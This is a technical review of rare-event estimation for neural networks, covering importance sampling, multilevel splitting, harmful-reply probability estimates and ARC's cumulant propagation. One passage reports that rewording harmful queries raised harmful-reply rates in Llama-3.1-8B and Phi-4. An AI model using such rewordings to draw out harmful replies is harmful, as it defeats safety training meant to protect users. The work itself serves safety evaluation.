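Both importance samplers beat both extrapolation methods. The random walk does best on the largest model, probably because combinations of tokens matter more there. But its loss of 1.48 is still equal to that of an estimator whose every estimate is 3.8 times too low or 11 times too high. When Wu and Hilton refitted the correction to minimise squared error in log-probability, the random walk was typically off by a factor of about 5 on the four-layer model, compared with 14 for the constant.

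The samplers need a separate run for each target token, whereas one set of plain draws covers all tokens. For 256 tokens, each sampler calls each model at least 17 million times per source. The same number of plain draws would estimate a probability of $10^{-6}$ to within about 25%, much better than a factor of 5. Importance sampling is therefore worthwhile here only for rarer tokens, or when only a few tokens matter.

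Parulekar and Liu object that the correction requires the true probabilities, which nobody has in practice. They score the raw estimates with a loss that stays finite at zero:

$$L(p,\hat p) = p^{\alpha-2}\int_p^{\hat p}\frac{t-p}{(t+\varepsilon)^{\alpha}}\,dt.$$

With $\alpha = 2$ and $\varepsilon = 0$, this is the Itakura–Saito loss. With $\alpha = 3/2$ and $\varepsilon = 0$, the loss is $2(\sqrt m + 1/\sqrt m - 2)$ whether the estimate is too high or too low by a factor $m$. A larger $\alpha$ penalises underestimates more, and a small positive $\varepsilon$ keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero.

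The next table gives the average losses on the earlier benchmark. The last column is for GA-AMLS, the paper's own method, which applies multilevel splitting to the activations.

| Loss | Layers | ITGIS | MHIS | QLD | GA-AMLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric ($\alpha = 3/2$) | 1 | 225 | 456 | 67 | 17 |
| Symmetric ($\alpha = 3/2$) | 2 | 443 | 453 | 54 | 51 |
| Symmetric ($\alpha = 3/2$) | 4 | 707 | 380 | 47 | 28 |
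| Harsher on underestimates ($\alpha = 2$) | 1 | 84,000 | 312,000 | 7.9 | 670 |
| Harsher on underestimates ($\alpha = 2$) | 2 | 338,000 | 285,000 | 2,000 | 20,500 |
| Harsher on underestimates ($\alpha = 2$) | 4 | 538,000 | 279,000 | 860 | 4,500 |

The importance samplers drop from first place to last, mainly because some of their estimates are zero. With the value of $\varepsilon$ used for the symmetric loss, a zero estimate has a loss of about 30 when the true probability is $10^{-9}$ and about 3,400 when it is $10^{-5}$. At $\alpha = 2$, these losses are about 3,000 and 30 million, so a single zero among 256 tokens can add more than 100,000 to the average loss. Parulekar and Liu also fixed a bug in the public code for QLD, which improved QLD's results.

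The choice between QLD and GA-AMLS depends on which errors matter more. QLD tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens, so it does better when underestimates are especially harmful. GA-AMLS is closer to the truth on average, but its errors vary more from token to token.

Guessing $10^{-7}$ for every token would score about 4.5 on the symmetric loss, better than any method in the table. In Wu and Hilton's tests, which used nearly the same loss as the $\alpha = 2$ rows, the best constant scored at most 2.6. The comparison is a little unfair to the methods, because the constant is chosen using the known range of the probabilities and a few very bad estimates can dominate an average. Still, the raw estimates seem much better at ranking tokens than at giving their probabilities, and the correction removes most of the error in scale.

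### Splitting in activation space

GA-AMLS fits a distribution to the activations from 65,536 random prompts and estimates the target token's probability under that distribution, so it doesn't need to search for prompts. For splitting, it scores each sample by the target token's score minus the highest score of any other token.

The algorithm works with 2,000 activation vectors, keeps the best 40% at each level and tries 900 moves per vector. The gradient of the fitted log density guides these moves towards typical activations.

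For a probability of $10^{-9}$, this takes about 23 levels and 41 million evaluations of the final layer. Each estimate took about 400 seconds on the two-layer model, compared with 1.3 seconds for QLD once the activations were available. By the reported operation counts, each estimate uses as much computation as roughly eight million plain draws. For 256 tokens, that is about two billion draws, nearly half the number used to establish the reference probabilities.

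Accuracy depends on the fitted distribution. Parulekar and Liu use independent Student-t distributions, which have heavier tails than a Gaussian. On 12 tokens with hexadecimal prompts, a Gaussian fit gave estimates at least a thousand times too low for 92% of the tokens. This happened for 8% of the tokens with the standard Student-t setting and for none with even heavier tails. The heavier tails may not suit other prompts, and some activations the sampler reaches may not correspond to any prompt.

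Repeating the runs does not reveal this error, because differences between runs on the same token accounted for at most 1.2% of the total variance in the logarithm of the error. Five runs would usually give about the same wrong estimate. As with an approximate posterior, the algorithm can precisely estimate a tail probability under the wrong distribution.

The reference values are also uncertain. At $p = 10^{-9}$, 4.3 billion draws contain about four hits, which gives a relative error of 48%. This is small compared with the estimators' errors. GA-AMLS's advantage over QLD on the symmetric loss also doesn't come only from the noisiest tokens. When Parulekar and Liu grouped the tokens by number of hits, GA-AMLS did better in every group except the most likely tokens (above about $5 \times 10^{-7}$), where QLD did better on the two larger models.

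### Weighting whole replies

When the prompt $c$ is fixed and the model samples its reply, each draw is a whole reply $x_1, \dots, x_n$. The model generates one token at a time, so the importance weight is a product:

$$W = \prod_{t=1}^{n} \frac{\pi(x_t \mid c, x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})}{q(x_t \mid c, x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})}.$$

Angell and colleagues average this weight over all replies, counting it as zero for any reply that an automated judge does not label harmful. Their proposal $q$ is a version of the model that produces harmful replies more often.

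The variance of the product can grow quickly with the length of the reply. Suppose that at some position the model chooses between two equally likely wordings, while the proposal chooses them with probabilities 55% and 45%. If the choice has no effect on whether the reply is harmful, it only adds noise and multiplies the average squared weight by

$$\frac{0.5^2}{0.55} + \frac{0.5^2}{0.45} \approx 1.01.$$

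With 200 such positions the factor is about 7, and with 1,000 it is about 23,000. The $e^K$ rule gives a smaller factor, about 150 for 1,000 positions. A slightly wrong variance in thousands of directions has the same effect, and the remedy is also the same, to depart from the original model at as few positions as possible.

A defensive mixture that gives the original model a share $\lambda$ bounds the importance weights by $1/\lambda$ only if the sampler picks one of the two models and uses it for the entire reply. If the sampler instead mixes the two models' probabilities at every token, the bound for a reply of $n$ tokens is $\lambda^{-n}$, which is far too large to help.

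Angell and colleagues tested five models on 313 harmful queries. With Llama-3.1-8B, choosing the most likely token at each step gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the queries. Randomly sampling 10,000 replies per query gave at least one harmful reply to 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the figures were 0.3% and 18%.

Errors by the judge matter more as the event gets rarer. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000, these errors alone would produce at least one apparent hit for 63% of the queries. The estimates therefore give the probability that the judge flags a reply, which may differ greatly from the probability that the reply is harmful.

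According to Angell and colleagues, importance sampling matches the 10,000-reply estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer replies, and 500 replies are enough for probabilities around $10^{-4}$. The 10,000-reply estimates are too noisy to confirm the second claim. At $p = 10^{-4}$, 10,000 replies drawn by plain sampling contain one hit on average, and none 37% of the time. The comparison also excludes queries without hits, which makes the remaining 10,000-reply estimates too high on average. Even with ten hits, which give an estimate of $10^{-3}$, the 95% confidence interval runs from $4.8 \times 10^{-4}$ to $1.8 \times 10^{-3}$.

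They also compared 500 weighted replies with 1,000 plain ones by counting the queries with a non-zero estimate. The weighted replies produced clearly more of these. This is unsurprising, since 1,000 plain replies contain a hit only about 10% of the time at $p = 10^{-4}$. But a single hit, however small its weight, makes an estimate non-zero, so the count is weak evidence of accuracy. Some of the estimates are as low as $5 \times 10^{-12}$, far too low to check with 10,000 plain replies.

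Angell and colleagues' test with reworded queries is more convincing. They had another model reword 309 of the queries in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more likely to draw a harmful reply, and estimated the probability of harm for every version. Rewording often changed the estimate by several orders of magnitude. For 100 of the queries, they then used plain sampling to draw 100 replies to the original and 100 to the version with the highest estimate. Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful reply to 11% of the originals and 61% of the high-estimate versions. For Phi-4, the share rose from 5% to 31%. The weighted estimates can therefore be used to identify riskier wordings, regardless of how accurate they are at the smallest probabilities.

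Estimates for many queries can also be used to forecast the highest probability of harm among $n$ new queries. If $F(\tau)$ is the share of queries whose probability of harm is at most $\tau$, the chance that this maximum exceeds $\tau$ is $1 - F(\tau)^n$. Estimating $F$ from 30% of the 7,725 reworded queries gave good predictions for the other 70%. But the split was random, so versions of the same query could appear in both parts, which makes the test easier than predicting entirely new queries.

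### Failures on near-perfect benchmarks

Kim and colleagues take nine questions based on GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics, and replace the names and numbers in them with parameters, which gives each question around 100,000 versions. The model answers a version $K$ times, and the event is a wrong majority answer, with ties counted as wrong.

The proposal gives every value of every parameter its own probability and treats the parameters as independent. The cross-entropy method fits these probabilities in ten rounds. Each round moves them a tenth of the way to the new fit, so that a few chance failures cannot dominate. The final proposal mixes in the original distribution with a weight of 10%, 30% or 50%.

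This works when the failures have something in common. The table shows six cases with a 10% share of the original distribution. Concentration is the total variation distance between the distribution of failures over the values of the most affected parameter and a uniform distribution, so 0 means the failures are evenly spread.

| Model | Question | $K$ | Failure rate | Concentration | Samples saved |
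|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Fruit harvest | 16 | 0.095% | 0.98 | 156 times |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Fruit harvest | 16 | 0.31% | 0.88 | 17 times |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Length of a fish | 16 | 0.061% | 0.90 | 16 times |
| gpt-oss-20b | Coloured balls | 24 | 0.034% | 0.90 | 4.5 times |
| gpt-oss-20b | Length of a fish | 24 | 0.017% | 0.93 | 3.6 times |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Popcorn | 16 | 2.6% | 0.21 | None |

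In the first row, nearly all the failures come from one multiplication, $35 \times 43$. The reported distances for the two numbers are 0.983 and 0.889, the largest possible for parameters with 60 and 9 values. Only 150 of the 81,000 versions contain this product, and the majority answer to them is wrong about half the time. An independent proposal can easily select these versions by favouring 35 for one parameter and 43 for the other.

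The two rows for gpt-oss-20b show that concentration doesn't guarantee a large saving. Some failures may depend on combinations of values that independent parameters can't represent, and rare failures give the algorithm less to learn from.

Larger votes usually increase the saving. For Gemini on the harvest question, the saving rose from almost nothing at $K = 4$ to a factor of 2.8 at $K = 8$ and 156 at $K = 16$. Voting removes random mistakes but leaves those the model makes repeatedly.

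The failure rates are low but still differ between models. On the fish question with $K = 16$, the rate was 0.025% for gpt-oss-20b, 0.033% for Gemini and 0.061% for Qwen, although all three have an accuracy above 99.9%.

Kim and colleagues computed a reference failure rate by storing 16 to 40 answers to every version and drawing a billion simulated votes from them. This rate is precise for the stored answers, but fresh answers could give a slightly different one. The researchers report savings only for settings whose 99% confidence intervals contained the reference value in 98 to 100 of 100 repetitions, and take the best of those settings. A user without a reference value could not choose the settings this way.

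The reduction in votes also depends on the accuracy required. For Gemini on the harvest question, plain Monte Carlo needs about 105,000 votes to reach 10% relative error. The ten fitting rounds use at least 5,000 votes in total, so the reduction could be at most 21-fold.

The cold-start problem returns when failures are very rare. No natural score measures how close a correct answer came to being wrong, so the algorithm can't raise a threshold in stages and has to find failures in its first draws. At a failure rate of $10^{-5}$, the "five nines" of the title, even the largest rounds, with 100,000 votes, would contain only one failure on average.

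For nine combinations of model and question, Kim and colleagues found no failures among about 100,000 versions and left those combinations out of the fitting. They report an upper bound of $5.3 \times 10^{-6}$ on these failure rates, based on a million votes without a failure. But those votes reuse the stored answers, so they carry less information than a million fresh ones. The lowest rate they measured with a fitted proposal was 0.017%, 17 times the five-nines rate.

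## Estimating rare outputs of wide networks without sampling

The extrapolation methods for language models still run the network on thousands of ordinary prompts. A wide network with random weights may not need to be run at all. Wu and colleagues, at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), draw the weights once, fix them, and use only those weights to estimate the average output over Gaussian inputs. Their algorithm calculates an approximate distribution for each layer from that of the layer before.

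The network has $L$ hidden layers of $n$ units each and no biases. Each weight has mean zero and variance $2/n$, and the activation is usually ReLU.

### Cumulants and Hermite polynomials

The algorithm describes each layer by its cumulants, written $\kappa$. The first cumulant of a variable is its mean. The second is the variance, or the covariance if there are two variables. The third is the average of $(X-\mu_X)(Y-\mu_Y)(Z-\mu_Z)$, which for a single variable measures skewness. Cumulants of every order follow from

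$$\mathbb{E}[X_1 \cdots X_k] = \sum_{\text{groupings}}\ \prod_{\text{groups } S} \kappa(X_i : i \in S),$$

where the sum runs over all ways of dividing the $k$ variables into groups. For two variables this gives $\mathbb{E}[XY] = \kappa(X)\kappa(Y) + \kappa(X,Y)$, so $\kappa(X,Y)$ is the covariance.

For a Gaussian, all cumulants from the third onwards are zero. The input to each unit in a wide random network is a sum of many small terms, so it is nearly Gaussian and a few low-order cumulants describe it well. It is also easy to compute how a weight matrix changes cumulants, because the cumulants of a weighted sum are weighted sums of the original cumulants.

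The activation function $\sigma$ is harder, and for this the algorithm uses Hermite polynomials. The first few are $\mathrm{He}_0 = 1$, $\mathrm{He}_1 = z$, $\mathrm{He}_2 = z^2-1$ and $\mathrm{He}_3 = z^3-3z$. Under a standard normal distribution, the product of two different Hermite polynomials averages to zero. We can therefore write $\sigma(z) = \sum_k \frac{c_k}{k!}\mathrm{He}_k(z)$ with $c_k = \mathbb{E}[\sigma(Z)\,\mathrm{He}_k(Z)]$. If two units have standard normal inputs with correlation $\rho$, the covariance of their outputs is

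$$\sum_{k \geq 1} \frac{c_k^2}{k!}\,\rho^k.$$

Two different units in a wide random network have a correlation of about $1/\sqrt{n}$, so the first term closely approximates their covariance. For ReLU and $\rho = 0.1$, it gives 0.025, and the exact covariance is 0.0258. But a unit has a correlation of 1 with itself, and the first term then gives a variance of 0.25 instead of 0.341. This error does not shrink with width, so the algorithm calculates variances separately. When Wu and colleagues removed this step and a related correction, the algorithm's error stopped falling as the network got wider.

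### One layer of the algorithm

The algorithm tracks cumulants up to order $K$. When $K = 2$, it starts each layer with the means $m$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the previous layer's outputs.

1. Multiply by the weights: $m \leftarrow Wm$ and $\Sigma \leftarrow W\Sigma W^\top$.
2. Treat the input to unit $i$ as a normal variable $Y_i$ with mean $m_i$ and variance $\Sigma_{ii}$. Calculate $a_i = \mathbb{E}[\sigma(Y_i)]$, $b_i = \mathbb{E}[\sigma(Y_i)^2]$ and the average slope $c_i = \mathbb{E}[\sigma'(Y_i)]$.
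3. Set the new means to $a_i$, the new variances to $b_i - a_i^2$ and the new covariances to $c_i c_j \Sigma_{ij}$.

For ReLU, all three averages have closed forms. After the last hidden layer, one more multiplication gives the mean outputs. With a single hidden layer, these means are exact because the inputs to its units are exactly Gaussian.

With $K = 3$, the algorithm also tracks the third cumulant of every triple of units and one number that summarises the fourth cumulants. Steps 2 and 3 use these to correct the Gaussian averages. A full table of third cumulants has $n^3$ entries, but storing it as a combination of smaller matrices reduces the computation by a factor of about $n$.

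### How error and computation depend on size

| $K$ | Cumulants tracked | Squared error falls like | Arithmetic operations, leading term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Means and the average variance | $1/n$ | $4n^2L$ |
| 2 | Means and covariances | $1/n^2$ | $7n^3L$ |
| 3 | Third cumulants as well | $1/n^3$ | $30n^3L^2$ |
| 4 | Fourth cumulants as well | $1/n^4$ | $24n^4L^2$ |

One run of the network takes about $2n^2L$ operations, so $K = 2$ takes as much computation as about $3.5n$ plain draws, or 900 at width 256.

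Wu and colleagues prove that, for a fixed depth and polynomial activations, the algorithm reaches a mean squared error of order $\varepsilon^2$ in time of order $n/\varepsilon^2$, compared with $n^2/\varepsilon^2$ for plain Monte Carlo. The result holds on average over random weights, and it requires $\varepsilon^2$ to shrink at least as fast as $1/n^2$ but no faster than some power of $1/n$. It does not cover ReLU networks, because ReLU is not a polynomial, so the evidence for them comes from experiments.

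Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error scales with depth $L$ and width $n$ as $(L/n)^K$, and their measurements roughly agree. Given the operation counts, this scaling would make the advantage over plain Monte Carlo at $K = 3$ proportional to $n^2/L^4$, so a network twice as deep would have to be four times as wide to keep it.

At width 256 and for equal computation, the best versions had a squared error about 1,000 times smaller than plain Monte Carlo's with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times smaller with four. With eight layers and $K = 4$, they did worse than plain Monte Carlo. Quasi-Monte Carlo, which spreads its points more evenly than random draws, improved on plain Monte Carlo by a factor of 1 to 10. These comparisons measure computation in arithmetic operations. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) acknowledges that plain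 Monte Carlo often does better when compared by running time, because nobody has yet optimised the code.

### The low-probability test

To estimate rare events, Wu and colleagues replaced the final ReLU with the indicator of $z > 3$, so the mean of each final unit is the probability that its input $z$ exceeds 3. The networks had width 256 and three ReLU layers before the threshold. Since each final unit's input has its own mean and variance, the probabilities range over several powers of ten.

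The third cumulant matters much more in the tail than near the centre. For a variable with mean 0, variance 1 and third cumulant $\kappa_3$, the leading correction to the normal tail is

$$P(Z > t) \approx \bar\Phi(t) + \frac{\kappa_3}{6}\,(t^2-1)\,\phi(t),$$

where $\bar\Phi$ is the normal tail probability and $\phi$ the normal density. The table applies this to a gamma distribution, shifted and rescaled to mean 0 and variance 1, with a skewness of 0.1.

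| Threshold $t$ | Normal tail | With third cumulant | True probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | $3.2 \times 10^{-5}$ | $6.5 \times 10^{-5}$ | $7.9 \times 10^{-5}$ |
| 6 | $9.9 \times 10^{-10}$ | $4.5 \times 10^{-9}$ | $1.9 \times 10^{-8}$ |

The correction removes most of the error at 4, but at 6, where the omitted terms matter more, the estimate is still too low by a factor of four. With a skewness of $-0.1$, the formula gives a slightly negative probability at 4.

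Wu and colleagues compared the algorithm at $K = 3$ with plain Monte Carlo at a similar operation count, which allowed plain Monte Carlo $N = 5{,}695$ draws. They grouped the probabilities by power of ten and divided the root-mean-square error in each group by the root-mean-square probability. At probabilities 100 times below $1/N$, or about $1.8 \times 10^{-6}$, the algorithm's relative error was under 30%. Plain Monte Carlo would need about 6.3 million draws to match that. The algorithm had lower error than every baseline until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times below $1/N$, or about $2 \times 10^{-8}$. For still rarer events, no method did much better than guessing zero.

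Guessing zero has a relative error of 100%, which is lower than the root-mean-square relative error of plain Monte Carlo once $p$ is below about $1/N$. If $p$ is 100 times smaller than $1/N$, about 99% of runs contain no hits and return zero. The other 1% usually contain one hit and return $1/N$, which is 100 times too high, and this raises the root-mean-square error to about ten times $p$. Plain Monte Carlo still provides an upper confidence bound through the rule of three, whereas cumulant propagation provides no error bound.

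The other two baselines combined sampling with extrapolation. One estimated the mean and variance of each final unit's input from the samples and assumed a normal tail. The other also estimated the third cumulant and applied the same final step as the algorithm. For probabilities below $1/N$, cumulant propagation was the most accurate, followed in order by sampling with three cumulants, sampling with two, guessing zero, and plain Monte Carlo.

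The third cumulant therefore helps, and calculating it from the weights is more accurate than estimating it from draws. With 5,695 draws from a nearly normal distribution, the estimated skewness has a standard error of about 0.03. By the formula above, an error of that size changes the estimated probability at $t = 4$ by a third of the normal tail probability.

The theorem does not explain this accuracy. At width 256 and $K = 3$, a squared error of order $1/n^3$ corresponds to an error of about $2 \times 10^{-4}$ in the estimate, a hundred times larger than the probabilities being estimated. The tail estimates can be more accurate than this because every correction contains the factor $\phi(t)$, so the errors shrink along with the probability until the growing polynomial factors become too large.

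Wu and colleagues did not test importance sampling or splitting, so whether either would outperform cumulant propagation is an open question. With 5,695 draws, importance sampling would match the 30% error if the proposal's chi-square divergence were below about 510. A normal distribution shifted to the most likely failure point would have a divergence of only about 5 if the boundary were flat. But the boundary of a random ReLU network curves in many of its 256 input directions, and finding the point takes extra computation. A proposal would also have to be fitted separately to each final unit, while one run of cumulant propagation covers all 256.

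### Reading the weights or sampling

ARC's researchers expect methods that read the weights to outperform sampling in general. In *Competing with sampling*, Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues (2025) conjecture that for any computation with a random input, a "mechanistic" estimator can match the squared error of plain sampling using the same amount of compute, given a suitable explanation of the computation's structure. A mechanistic estimator deduces the average output from how the computation works, though the term has no formal definition yet. Wu and colleagues extend the conjecture from plain sampling to every estimation procedure, provided the mechanistic estimator also receives the training history of any trained weights. Their intuition is that checking things at random should never be better than choosing deliberately what to check.

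The conjecture also covers importance sampling with a learned proposal. An importance sampler is itself a computation that takes random numbers as input and returns an estimate whose average is $p$, so the conjecture implies that some mechanistic estimator has a squared error no larger than the sampler's in the same time. For rare events, this is a much stronger claim than matching plain Monte Carlo, because always guessing zero already does that when $p$ is below $1/N$.

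However, the conjecture does not supply the estimator or the explanation, and a good proposal could use the same structure. Neyman and colleagues give the example of a catastrophe that requires three independent conditions, each with probability $10^{-6}$. Someone who knows this can estimate each probability separately and multiply them to get $10^{-18}$. Neyman and colleagues say this takes about three million draws, although a 10% relative error would take about 300 million, with each draw checked for all three conditions. Plain Monte Carlo would need $10^{20}$ draws for the same error. But if the three conditions depend on separate parts of the input, an importance sampler can also fit a proposal to each part. Its weights would correct for any remaining dependence, which multiplication ignores.

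Cumulant propagation could also supply the proposal. For standard Gaussian inputs, the gradient of $\ln p$ with respect to the input mean equals the mean of the zero-variance proposal. Because the algorithm's estimate of $p$ is differentiable, one could estimate this mean without first sampling any rare events, then use a normal distribution centred there as the proposal. The importance weights would correct for the error from truncating the cumulants. This would avoid the cold-start problem, but no one appears to have published an experiment on it.

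ARC also hoped to prove the stronger claim that a mechanistic estimator can always beat plain sampling by at least a logarithmic factor. Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026), in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, found such estimators for several problems. An internal OpenAI model then found a counterexample to the general claim, and the proof checker Lean confirmed it. The counterexample concerns the number of queries to the function, and extending it to computing time may require an extra hardness assumption. It does not refute the original conjecture about matching sampling. Hilton and colleagues add that quasi-Monte Carlo often achieves the same speedup without being mechanistic, so beating plain sampling does not prove that a method relies on an understanding of the network.

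### Deeper networks

A public contest in 2026 tested both approaches on deeper random networks. Contestants had to estimate mean activations, not rare-event probabilities, within a fixed number of operations. In the Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, the organisers wrote that they strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling.

The first phase used networks of width 256 and depth 32. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* reports that the best methods in that phase tended to be variations of sampling. *A technique census of Phase 1*, a participant's survey of the published entries, reports that the error of the $K = 3$ algorithm grew by factors of 3.1, 7.9 and 11.8 over the three doublings of depth from 4 to 32. The conjectured $L^3$ growth would give a factor of 8 per doubling, so the error grew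 faster than conjectured in the last one.

For the second phase, the organisers changed the width to 1,024 and the depth to 16, which raises $n^2/L^4$ by a factor of 256. The published $K = 3$ algorithm would have needed almost four times the new budget. In *Everything we tried*, the contestant 504aldo describes a leaner version that uses about half the budget, thanks to an exact regrouping of the matrix products, and reports a score about 200 times better than pure sampling. Compressing the third cumulants from earlier layers later reduced the computation to just over a third of the budget. Width and depth thus seem to determine which approach performs better.

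Combining the two approaches gave only modest gains. The survey reports that using cumulant-style estimates as control variates for a sampler reduced the error by a factor of up to 2.39 in the first phase. In the second phase, 504aldo could not get more than a factor of 1.5. Neither result is much evidence about proposals for rare events, where a small change in where the samples fall can reduce the error far more.

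### Trained networks

Training breaks the assumption that makes a few cumulants sufficient, because it can give particular combinations of units large high-order cumulants, for example if a later unit responds only when several earlier ones are active together. An algorithm that stops at $K = 3$ would miss these cumulants, and tracking every higher cumulant would take far too much computation. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (Hilton, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to other problems, such as counting solutions to random logical formulas, but these have no learned parameters either.

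Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16. This worked slightly less well than ordinary training with the same amount of computation. They suggest that the estimates may become less reliable as the weights move away from their random starting values. The errors in the estimates also repeat at every training step, so they do not average out as sampling errors do.

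ARC's proposed solution is to record the structure that training adds and pass it to the estimator as "advice". Winer (2026), in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, describes a plan, not yet carried out, to estimate the probability of catastrophic failure this way and then train the model to reduce it, without having to observe a failure.

The algorithm also needs a formula for the input distribution, so it cannot start from a collection of real images or prompts. It does not apply directly to a Bayesian network, because it treats the weight matrices as known. One could run it for each posterior draw to average over random inputs, but the draws would still miss the dangerous networks if those are rare in the posterior.
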